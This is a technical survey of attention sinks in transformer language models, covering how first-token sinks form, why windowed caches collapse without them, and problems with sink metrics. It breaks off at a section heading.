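# Attention sinks and default attention targets in sliding-window layers

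## Attention, windows and why heads need somewhere to rest

An attention sink is a token (a word or piece of a word) that receives a large share of attention in a transformer language model, whatever the text is about. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a fixed start marker with no meaning of its own. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions, so it seems odd that trained models direct so much of it at an empty marker. The common explanation is that the model has to assign its attention weights to some token, and the first one is a harmless choice.

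Many recent models restrict attention in most of their layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. This saves memory on long inputs, but it also means that almost no position in a long text can attend to the first token in those layers.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the layer's output is the sum of separate contributions, one per head, so it makes sense to study what a single head does.

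A head has four learned matrices. With the first it turns the residual-stream vector at the current position $t$ into a query $q_t$. With the second and third it turns the vector at each visible position $j$ into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The score of a position is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d$. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

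$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sum stops at $t$ because a model that predicts the next token has a causal mask, which hides later positions. The weights are positive and add up to exactly one. The head averages the values under these weights, multiplies the average by its fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $t$:

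$$h_t = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues separate this computation into two parts. The QK circuit, formed by the queries and keys, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit, formed by the values and output matrix, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. Attention heat maps show only the QK part. A weight of 0.9 on a token adds a lot to the head's output if the token's value vector is large, but almost nothing if that vector is close to zero.

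Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token matches the query. As an illustration, suppose a query can reach 100 tokens and none of them matches, so every score is 0. Each token gets a weight of 0.01, and the head outputs an average over all of them. If the first token instead has a score of 8 for every query, it gets about 97% of the weight. When another token does match, with a score of 12, that token gets about 98% and the first token drops to about 2%. A constant high score like this gives the head a default target, a token that receives most of its attention when nothing matches.

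### Sliding windows, local layers and global layers

A sliding window changes only the range of the sums in these formulas. With window size $w$, the query at position $t$ attends to positions $t-w+1$ to $t$, a total of $w$ tokens including the current one. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) writes the lower limit as $\max(1, t-w+1)$ because the first few positions have fewer than $w$ tokens behind them. For a text of $N$ tokens, the computation grows with $N \times w$ instead of $N^2$.

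Sliding windows also save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all tokens that later queries may need (the KV cache), and a layer with a window can drop everything older than the window. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that for a model with 2 billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens, the cache added 60% to the model's memory when every layer had full attention, but less than 15% when the model mixed full-attention layers with layers that had a window of 1,024 tokens.

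Models now commonly mix local layers, which attend only within the window, with global layers, which attend to every earlier token. Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, repeats a pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) specifies that its window of 1,024 tokens includes the current position. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the global layers are numbers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. The two gpt-oss models alternate local and global layers and use a window of 128 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a more recent on-device model that has three local layers for every global one and a window of 2,048 tokens.

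In a local layer with window $w$, only queries at positions up to $w$ can attend to the first token of the sequence. In Gemma 3, the query at position 1,025 is the first that cannot. In a text of 32,768 tokens, about 97% of the queries in Gemma 3's local layers cannot reach the first token, and with a window of 128 the figure is above 99%. Information from the start of the text can still arrive indirectly, because each layer passes on what the layer below gathered. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) points out that this extends the reach to roughly $l \times w$ tokens after $l$ layers. But this does not help a head that needs a default target, because the head can put weight only on positions inside its own window.

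### Anatomy of the first-token sink

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a sink works in a full-attention model, using Meta's open model LLaMA3-8B Base. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its residual stream depends only on its own embedding. From the second block onward, a few dimensions of that residual stream take extreme values, known as massive activations, which make it far larger than any other token's.

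Before a layer computes keys and values, it rescales each vector to a standard size. For the first token, this keeps the few extreme dimensions and shrinks all the others, and the resulting key lies in a different region from the keys of ordinary tokens. The key is short, which by itself would lower its attention scores. But each score is a dot product, which also depends on the cosine of the angle between key and query, and Gu and colleagues found that this angle is small for most queries. The high cosine more than makes up for the short key. The first token's value vector is also short, so the attention it receives adds little to the output. Gu and colleagues liken the sink to a key bias that stores surplus attention and contributes nothing to the values.

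In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues study where the massive activation comes from, working mainly on Llama-2-7B. They noticed that every later token receives an average of many value vectors, which evens out their differences. The first token receives only its own value, so its attention output varies much more from input to input. The output matrix preserves this difference. In the feed-forward sublayer that follows, which processes each position separately, a few neurons with unusually large weights respond to the first token and hardly at all to the rest, and they write into a handful of dimensions. Attention to the first token jumps in the next layer.

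Two interventions support this chain. When Li and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink. Amplifying the difference between the token's attention output and the average, with the original mask in place, also produced a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so increasing the output's size alone does not create a sink.

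To count sinks across a model, Gu and colleagues average the attention that each head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to position $k$, over all $T$ tokens of a text that can see it, and then take the share of heads above a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{A_{k,k}^{l,h} + A_{k+1,k}^{l,h} + \dots + A_{T,k}^{l,h}}{T-k+1}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

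Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each, so $L \times H$ counts all the heads in the model. They set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$, and concede that no principle dictates the threshold. With $k = 1$ the metric gives the following percentages of heads with a first-token sink:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
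| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B Base | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA3-8B Base | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The sink largely persists on random input, so it does not depend on the text making sense. It disappears in three of the models when the whole sequence is one repeated token. In those models, the identical tokens end up with identical residual streams, every position has a massive activation, and attention spreads across the positions.

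The metric needs care in models with sliding windows. At the standard setting of $T = 64$, the first token is visible to every query in Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, so the metric never tests queries whose window excludes it. In longer texts, queries beyond the window give the first token zero weight, so $\alpha_1$ in a local layer cannot exceed $w/T$. With a window of 128, no head can pass the 0.3 threshold once the text is longer than about 430 tokens, however strongly its early queries attend to the first token. A low sink rate on long inputs is therefore partly due to this upper bound.

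### Attending to nothing

If the first token's value is close to zero, its attention weight works like a volume control. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out the algebra. Dropping the first token's term from the output leaves

$$h_t \approx (1 - A_{t,1})\; W_O \sum_{j=2}^{t} \tilde{A}_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where the weights $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ are the remaining attention, rescaled to add up to one. With 97% of its attention on the sink, a head writes 3% of what it would otherwise write. This is no-op attention: the head runs as usual and adds next to nothing to the residual stream.

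Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show such a head in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* It is in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model that uses full attention in every layer. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise, the head attends to the start token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, which fits this pattern. They compare the head to an if-else statement and speak of an approximate no-op. It is only approximate because the start token's value vector is short but not zero. When the first token is always the same start marker, a resting head still writes a small vector in a fixed direction, much like a constant bias.

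Researchers described the idea behind attention sinks in 2019, using the terms "null attention" and "no-op" heads. Xiao and colleagues later introduced the term "attention sink". Their StreamingLLM method keeps the first few tokens in the cache when a window slides past them.

Experiments that remove the softmax constraint suggest that it helps cause attention sinks. Gu and colleagues pre-trained small models in which a sigmoid scores each token independently, so the weights need not add up to one. The sink rate fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, with nearly the same validation loss (3.70 against 3.73). When they kept the sigmoid but divided each score by the total, the rate was 30.24%. At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without that division again nearly eliminated sinks (2.46% against 45.11%), at a slightly worse loss. They claim only that the constraint explains sinks at least in part.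 That seems right, because the constraint explains why heads must put their attention somewhere but not why so many are idle so often.

### Why idle heads may be useful

Barbero and colleagues' answer to this second question is that heads that do nothing slow down what they call over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors of different positions, and with enough layers or a long enough text, repeated blending makes the vectors alike until the model can no longer tell tokens apart.

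Barbero and colleagues formally bound how much a small change in token $i$ can alter token $j$ in the last layer. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers, then adds up these products. Under the causal mask, the first token receives nothing from later tokens, so attention on it cannot pass on changes in those tokens. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

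They tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt ("greatest" to "best") and tracking how far the change spread, with and without the start token. Without it, the attention patterns became smoother and the change spread much further. However, in their own training runs, models that had always had the start token in first place performed much worse without it, with the loss rising from 2.69 to 7.56 in one case. If Gemma 7B depends on its start token to the same degree, some of the extra spread may simply be a result of the model working poorly without it.

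The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts, where there is more to mix, and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of data, and found almost no sinks at a context length of 128 and many at longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, under a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a first-token sink rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Both results are consistent with over-mixing, but the second has other possible explanations. For example, the larger model has sixteen times as many heads, so it may have more specialists like the apostrophe head that do little on most tokens.

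*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that the sink is a null position with the view that it is a staging area where the model stores information for later. The causal mask nearly rules out the second view for the absolute first token, because that position cannot take in anything from the rest of the text. The second view remains possible for sinks at later positions, such as full stops, which can attend to earlier tokens.

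### One behaviour, several circuits

Work from 2026 indicates that models form first-token sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to three interacting parts: a learned query bias, the first feed-forward sublayer's treatment of the position signal, and the key matrix. Setting the query bias to zero reduced average attention to the first position from 0.563 to 0.251. Replacing the first position's signal with the second's reduced it to 0.017, while blanking the first token's embedding made no real difference. Yet many architectures without a query bias, or without such a position signal, still form sinks.

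Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that in the Llama models they studied, the sink forms within the first two blocks because of the asymmetry of the causal mask. Removing the start token from Llama-3.1-8B weakened the sink only in those two blocks. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the same removal cut the sink rate from 87.45% to 1.87%, so the sink there depends on the start token's embedding. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention in Mistral's training, but leave a detailed examination of this explanation to later work.

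All of these circuits end in a key at one fixed position, and a head can use that key only while the position is visible. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work on models with both layer types, in which the global layers have a first-token sink and the local layers have none. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar alternation in gpt-oss-20b, whose heads also have a learned sink logit, an extra term in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention and has no value vector. The softmax weights in a local layer still add up to one when the first token is outside the window. What does a head do when it can't see the first token and nothing in its window matches?

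## What goes wrong when a window is imposed on a full-attention model

The earliest evidence comes from models trained without a window. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) limited the cache of several such models to the most recent keys and values. The models' predictions stayed good until the first tokens dropped out of the cache, then collapsed.

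### The StreamingLLM experiments

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B, which Meta had trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, on a book of 65,000 tokens. They varied what each new token could attend to and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The figures for full attention and for recomputation come from the 2024 conference version of their paper.

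| What each new token can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All earlier tokens (full attention) | 5641 |
| The last 1,024 tokens (plain window) | 5158.07 |
| The first 4 tokens and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4 tokens, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |
| Recent tokens only, recomputed from scratch at every step | 5.43 |

Full attention fails here because the book is about sixteen times as long as the texts in the model's training, which is a separate problem from the window's. The plain window is more usefully compared with recomputation, which discards the cache at every step and runs the model afresh on the recent tokens, as if the text began there. The oldest of these tokens then has nothing before it, so it can become a sink as a real first token does. The plain window gives the model the same recent text, and its cached vectors also carry traces of older text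 that recomputation discards. Yet the plain window's perplexity is almost a thousand times higher than recomputation's, so a lack of information cannot be the cause.

Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM always keeps the first four tokens in the cache. It matches the perplexity of recomputation and runs up to 22.2 times faster.

Another experiment varied the number of initial tokens in the cache, using 400,000 tokens from the same collection of books. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

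| Initial tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

The damage varies by model. Llama-2-7B becomes useless without its first tokens, while Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B get clearly worse but still predict text. Keeping a single initial token restores all of the performance in three of the four models tested. Only Llama-2-7B needs more, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that one or two tokens are not enough and that four generally are. Their explanation fits Llama 2 well: its developers added the start marker before cutting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token, and the model learned to spread its sink over several positions.

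The collapse is just as clear in question answering. Xiao and colleagues joined questions from the ARC science benchmark into one stream and had the chat versions of Llama 2 answer them in turn with a 1,024-token cache. On the easier set, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.29% correctly when given each question separately, 0.12% with a plain window, and 91.37% with StreamingLLM.

### Position or content

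Xiao and colleagues conclude that the absolute position of the first tokens matters more than their content. They replaced the first four tokens of a book with newlines, which have no information about the book, and the model still attended heavily to the newlines. Keeping the newlines in the cache brought perplexity down to 5.60, close to the 5.40 of the original tokens.

The newlines were at the start of the sequence when the model processed them, so they had a first token's index and no earlier tokens to attend to. The newline test does not show which of these two aspects of position matters. In Li and colleagues' masking experiment, a token at index 10 became a sink once they blocked it from attending to earlier tokens, which suggests that the missing context matters rather than the index. The newline test also used only one substitute token, in one model. Content can matter in other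 models, since Mistral-7B-v0.3's sink nearly disappears without its start marker.

Training experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that a start marker helps a sink to form but is not necessary. Their models with a start marker formed a first-position sink sooner, but those without one eventually had a stronger sink in the early layers.

Most current models encode the distance between a query and a key in their attention scores. In StreamingLLM, that distance would keep growing for the first tokens if they stayed in the cache with their original positions. Xiao and colleagues therefore number the tokens by their place in the cache, a step they call crucial. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, compared renumbering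 with keeping the original positions and found no significant difference. The two results may be compatible, since StreamingLLM ran on streams of 4 million tokens, where the original distances would far exceed any in training.

### What happens inside a head

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in the softmax denominator. A sink's exponentiated score makes up most of the denominator, so when the sink leaves the cache, the denominator shrinks and all the other attention weights grow.

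Take a head that sees 128 tokens. One is a sink with a score of 7, and the other 127 have a score of 0. Since $e^7 \approx 1097$ and $e^0 = 1$, the sink gets

$$\frac{1097}{1097 + 127} \approx 0.896$$

of the attention, and each other token gets $1/1224 \approx 0.0008$. Now the window slides on, the sink leaves, and an ordinary token with a score of 0 takes its place. All 128 tokens have the same score, so each gets $1/128 \approx 0.0078$. The weight of each remaining token has risen about 9.6 times, although neither the query nor any of the remaining keys has changed.

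A lemma in *PeekKV* (2026), a study of which cached tokens a model can discard, covers the general case. Removing a token with weight $A_{t,s}$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1 - A_{t,s})$. If $o_t$ is the weighted sum of values before the removal and $v_s$ is the value of the removed token, the sum changes by exactly

$$\Delta o_t = \frac{A_{t,s}}{1 - A_{t,s}}\,(o_t - v_s)$$

For a sink, $v_s$ is close to zero, so the head's output is roughly the same mixture as before, scaled by $1/(1 - A_{t,s})$. The output doubles if the sink held half of the attention and grows a hundredfold if it held 99%. Xiao and colleagues measured the attention from the 4,096th token to the first in Llama-2-7B. Averaged over the heads in each layer, it was often more than half of the token's total attention, except in the two lowest layers.

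The size of the effect depends on what the head is doing at that moment. The next table keeps the sink's score at 7 and gives one of the ordinary tokens a higher score:

| Score of the best-matching ordinary token | Sink's weight | That token's weight with the sink | Its weight without the sink | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no match) | 0.896 | 0.0008 | 0.0078 | 9.6 times |
| 3 (weak match) | 0.882 | 0.016 | 0.137 | 8.4 times |
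| 12 (strong match) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.007 times |

Losing the sink barely changes the output of a head with a strong match. It harms heads without one, which had been giving almost no weight to the other tokens in view. A weak match that used to contribute under 2% of the average now contributes 14%, and nothing offsets it. In models like Llama 2, where most heads have a first-token sink, this happens in many heads of nearly every layer at once. The residual stream then contains large additions that were absent in training. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from this altered vector, and its own errors carry into later layers.

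This also explains why removing a sink differs from zeroing its weight after the softmax. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) draws this distinction for cached tokens in general. Multiplying a token's weight by zero after the softmax only removes its value from the output. Removing the token before the softmax also takes its key out of the denominator, which redistributes its attention to the remaining tokens. For a sink with a value near zero, zeroing the weight changes almost nothing, while removing the sink before the softmax produces the 9.6-fold increase.

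The denominator account fits the evidence, but StreamingLLM does not test it in isolation. Each experiment restores the sink's key and value together, so some of the recovery could come from the small constant vector that the sink's value supplies. A direct test would remove the sink but keep its exponentiated score in the denominator. The account might also explain why Falcon-7B degrades much less than Llama-2-7B. If Falcon's sinks are weaker, removing them would increase the remaining attention weights less, but this is a guess because Xiao and colleagues did not report sink strength for Falcon.

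### Evicting from the cache and masking the forward pass

A model can lose its first token in two ways, and published results often mix them. Eviction removes the token from the cache during generation. According to *MomentKV* (2026), systems evict either once, after the model has processed the whole prompt, or continuously as new tokens arrive. Masking restricts the attention computation so that, in each windowed layer, every position in the prompt and the output attends only to its own window.

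If a model processes a text one token at a time and evicts everything older than the window at each step, eviction is equivalent to a sliding-window mask, apart from how the tokens are numbered. The two differ when the model first reads the prompt with full attention and starts evicting only afterwards. The prompt's stored keys and values are then undistorted, because every prompt token could attend to the sink when the model computed them. Under a mask, prompt tokens beyond the first window pass through the layers without access to the sink, and the cache stores the distorted results.

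Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWAA* (short for Sliding Window Attention Adaptation), ran an experiment that shows how much this matters. They masked the prompt with a window of about 2,000 tokens and then switched back to full attention for the answer, so that each generated token could attend to the entire prompt, including the first token. They also varied how many initial tokens the prompt tokens could see in addition to their window. The task was to answer questions about long chat histories, averaging 24,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

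| Model | Full attention throughout | 0 kept | 10 kept | 100 kept | 1,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 73.0 | 11.8 | 38.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.0 | 14.2 | 20.6 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 79.2 | 0.2 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.2 |

With no initial tokens kept, Llama-3.1-8B answered nothing correctly, even though the tokens it generated could attend to the sink. Restoring access to the sink during generation does not repair a cache that the model filled without it. Keeping the first 10 tokens helps all four models. Keeping 100 further improves the two thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This further gain probably has little to do with sinks, because a handful of tokens was enough in StreamingLLM. It could come from keeping instructions near the start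 of the prompt.

### What the retained tokens restore

Keeping the first tokens stops the collapse, but it does not restore the text outside the window. On a multiple-choice benchmark in Yu and colleagues' study, where random guessing scores 25%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.2% with full attention. With a 2,000-token window in every layer and no initial tokens, it scored 0.0%. A model that only lacked the relevant passage would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so a score of zero suggests that it had stopped producing usable answers. Keeping ten initial tokens raised the score to 28.9%, slightly above chance. On the chat-history questions, where guessing does not help, the same change raised the score only from 0.6% to 1.8%.

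StreamingLLM has the same limit. In a retrieval test with a 2,048-token cache, Xiao and colleagues measured 75.30% accuracy when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and 0.00% when it was 2,300 tokens back.

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* applies the method as a mask to models from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, without further training. Each token attends to the first four tokens and to the most recent ones, with a window size of 64. Across six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the models kept 99.0% of their full-attention score on average. This average overstates how well the models tolerate the window, because most of the benchmarks have short questions and even a small window hides little of them. On MMLU, where each prompt included five worked examples, the models kept 93.2%. For one model, QwQ-32B, the windowed and full-attention scores are identical to the decimal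 on all six benchmarks, which looks like a copying error or a window that was never active.

Losses are large on tasks that need more of the text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves step by step, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.8% with full attention, 2.7% with a window of 64 and 49.2% with a window of 512. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.6%, 0.0% and 41.7% in the same settings. On the long-context benchmark RULER, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.9% with full attention and 24.5% with a window of 512. The number of retained tokens was always four, so we can't tell from these results how much the sinks contributed.

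Muennighoff and colleagues keep the whole prompt, not just the sink, along with a window of recent tokens. This lets Qwen3-1.7B reason at length without retraining. A plain window did much worse on long reasoning tasks, which they attribute to losing the task description. That is plausible, but the plain window also loses the first-token sink, so their comparison can't separate the two causes. Testing a version that kept only the first four tokens along with the recent window would have separated them.

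### A mismatch between training and use

In all of these experiments, the model learned its weights with full attention and then ran with a window. During training, every query could reach the first token. A head could give that token a high score, which enlarged the softmax denominator and kept the head's output small even if its scores for other tokens were not precisely tuned. Training never penalised the head for what it would output without the sink, because the sink was always available. The window puts the sink out of reach of later queries when the weights are already fixed.

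In a model trained with a window, by contrast, most queries on long texts have no first token in view. Each bad output from a head at rest therefore raises the training loss, and gradient descent can change the weights in response. The head might learn to use another token as a default target, or learn values that cancel out. The StreamingLLM collapse does not show whether either happens. It shows only that heads which learned to depend on a sink fail when it disappears. The models that collapsed had all learned to use a first token that was always in view, so the streaming experiments do not support the broader claim in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a later account by StreamingLLM's first author, that the sink is "a mechanism that every Transformer model relies on".

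If the failure comes from a mismatch, further training with the window should reduce it, even if later tokens still can't attend to the first token. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 16,000 long texts, adjusting only small additions to the query, key and value matrices. They again used a window on the prompt and full attention for the answer. Before fine-tuning, keeping ten initial tokens raised accuracy on the chat-history questions from 11.8% to 38.2%. Afterwards, the model scored 57.9% with no initial tokens and 59.0% with ten. Almost all of the benefit from keeping the initial tokens had gone, although the architecture was the same and, without those tokens, prompt tokens beyond the window still could not attend to the sink.

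Yu and colleagues call the retained initial tokens "largely optional" after fine-tuning. But on the RULER benchmark, where the model must find several facts hidden in 128,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 0.4% with no initial tokens, 9.2% with ten and 13.4% with a hundred. Some heads may still depend on the sink, or the initial tokens may help with the task in some other way.

Fine-tuned models also still struggle to use text far outside the window. When the window applied to the answer as well as the prompt, the fine-tuned model reached only 18.8% on the chat-history questions, and keeping the first hundred tokens did not help. It reached 63.6% when half of its layers had full attention. *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds reinforcement learning as a second training stage. Existing fine-tuning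 texts come mostly from full-attention models, and a step in them may depend on something far outside the window. Reinforcement learning trains the windowed model on its own solutions instead, so it can learn to keep the information it needs inside the window.

Models trained with a window from the start don't need a distant first token on at least some tasks. In *MesaNet* (2025), reference models with a four-token window scored slightly below a full-attention model on several common-sense benchmarks, but clearly lower on others that need more context.

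## Whether a sink forms when the model is trained with windows

In a model trained with windows of $w$ tokens, only the first $w$ queries can see the first token. Training might produce a sink there that only those queries use, a sink on the window-edge token (the oldest token that a given query can see), or no sink at all. Gu and colleagues trained small models with windows of various sizes. A sink formed on the first token but not on the window-edge token, and small windows seemed to prevent it. The result for small windows is the least secure, because the highest score that a head can reach on their sink metric falls as the window shrinks.

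### The window experiment

Gu and colleagues used the Llama 2 design at a much smaller scale, with ten layers of eight heads each and about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each model trained for 20,000 steps of about 1 million tokens, so it went through its data about four times. With full attention, the sink rate was 18.18%, or about 15 of the model's 80 heads.

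The window experiment limited each query to the most recent $w$ tokens and repeated training for several values of $w$. The paper writes the new training objective as predicting each token from the $w$ tokens before it. This is exact only for a single layer, since with more layers, information from older tokens still arrives indirectly through the layers below.

In the trained models, queries at positions up to $w$ attended heavily to the absolute first token, as they do in a full-attention model. Later queries could not see that token, and they typically gave no unusual share of attention to the window-edge token, the earliest one they could see. Gu and colleagues report similar behaviour in Mistral-7B, an open model with a sliding window, but give no figures for it. They measured a sink rate of 97.49% in Mistral-7B on texts of 64 tokens, which are far shorter than the model's window, so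 the figure covers only queries that can see the first token.

Gu and colleagues also found that sinks emerged only when the window was large enough, and they conclude that a smaller window prevents them. In their conference slides, they say only that a small window "mitigates" the sink.

### A ceiling in the sink metric

If queries that cannot see the first token count as zeros, a head's score on the sink metric cannot exceed $w/T$. The test texts had 64 tokens and the threshold was 0.3, so with a window of 19 tokens or fewer no head can pass, even if every query that sees the first token gives it all of its attention. The requirement stays high for somewhat larger windows:

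| Window size | Highest possible score | Average attention needed from queries that see the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.13 | cannot pass |
| 16 | 0.25 | cannot pass |
| 20 | 0.31 | 96% |
| 32 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 64 or more | 1.00 | 30% |

In a hypothetical head, every query after the first puts half of its attention on the first token whenever that token is in its window. With a window of 64, the head scores 0.51 and counts as a sink head. With a window of 32, the queries that can still attend to the first token behave the same way, but the score drops to 0.26 and the head no longer counts as a sink head.

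Gu and colleagues include all positions in the metric's denominator, and their appendix describes no correction for masked queries, though their released code may contain one. Without a correction, the metric would show no sinks for windows under 20 tokens, whatever the models had learned, and would understate sinks for windows between 20 and 64 tokens. The ceiling has no effect at 64 tokens or more, so a difference between a window of 64 and a larger one reflects a difference between the models.

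Dividing by the number of queries that can see the first token would remove the ceiling but introduce the opposite bias. In a small window, these queries are the earliest in the text and have few other tokens to attend to. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the second query gives the first token a weight of 1/2, the third gives it 1/3, and so on. With a window of 9, these weights average 0.31, so the corrected metric would count a head as having a sink even if it has no preference for the first token. A fair comparison would measure each score against this even-spread baseline.

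The metric is also blind to a sink on the window-edge token, which is a different token for each query. Any given token is at the edge for exactly one query. A head that always put all of its attention on the edge would therefore give an ordinary token a score of at most $1/w$. Detecting such a head takes an average along the edge itself:

$$E = \frac{1}{T-w}\sum_{t=w+1}^{T} A_{t,\,t-w+1}$$

Gu and colleagues do not define such an average. A strong edge sink would appear in an attention map as a bright diagonal line, but a weak one could go unnoticed.

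### A smaller network with a different metric

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, ran a similar test with a metric that has no such ceiling. Their network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. Each input has 17 tokens: eight item-label pairs, then a final item whose label the network must predict. At least one of the eight items belongs to the same class as the final one, so the network can find the right label in the input. They trained the network with windows of 5, 9 and 13 tokens.

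For each token $j$, their metric gives the share of queries that attend to it with a weight above 0.2, counting only the queries that can see it. They average this share over the $L$ layers and over 10,000 inputs:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\text{number of queries with } A^{(l)}_{t,j} > 0.2}{\text{number of queries that can see } j}$$

Wu and colleagues found that a sink on the absolute first token became more likely to appear as the window grew, which agrees with the result of Gu and colleagues. The metric does not explain this trend, because if attention were spread evenly, the score would fall as the window grew. Only the first four queries would give the first token more than 0.2, so the score would be 4/5 with a window of 5, 4/9 with a window of 9 and 4/13 with a window of 13.

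But their network is very different from a language model. It has no feed-forward sublayers between its attention layers, so a sink can't form through the kind of neurons that Li and colleagues identified in Llama 2. Its windows also cover 29% to 76% of the input, a much larger share than a local layer covers in a long text. The experiment supports the claim that smaller windows weaken the sink, but it can't establish the window size at which a language model would lose it.

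Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the sink forms on the first token of the sequence. They treat the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every position that can attend to it. Only the first token has a path to every position. They prove that, as the number of layers grows without limit, each position's output comes to depend entirely on the first token. This happens with or without a window, but more slowly when the window is smaller.

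The theorem is only loosely connected to attention sinks because it is about influence that accumulates over many layers, while a sink is a high attention weight within one layer. With a window of 1,024, the query at position 5,000 gives the first token zero weight in every layer, however much indirect influence that token has. The proof also leaves out residual connections and feed-forward sublayers.

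The theorem's bound is very weak for long texts, too. For a text of $N$ tokens, it limits the influence of token $j$ after $t$ layers to

$$C\left(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon^{m}\right)^{t/(2m)}, \qquad m = \left\lceil\frac{N-1}{w-1}\right\rceil$$

where $C$ is a constant below one and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on all the attention weights. For 32,768 tokens and a window of 1,024, $m$ is 33. Since 1,024 weights have to add up to one, $\epsilon$ is at most 1/1,024, and $\epsilon^{33}$ is below $10^{-99}$. At any realistic depth, the bound has hardly moved from its starting value, so it gives no reason to expect the first token to dominate in a real model.

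### Signs of a sink in hidden states and values

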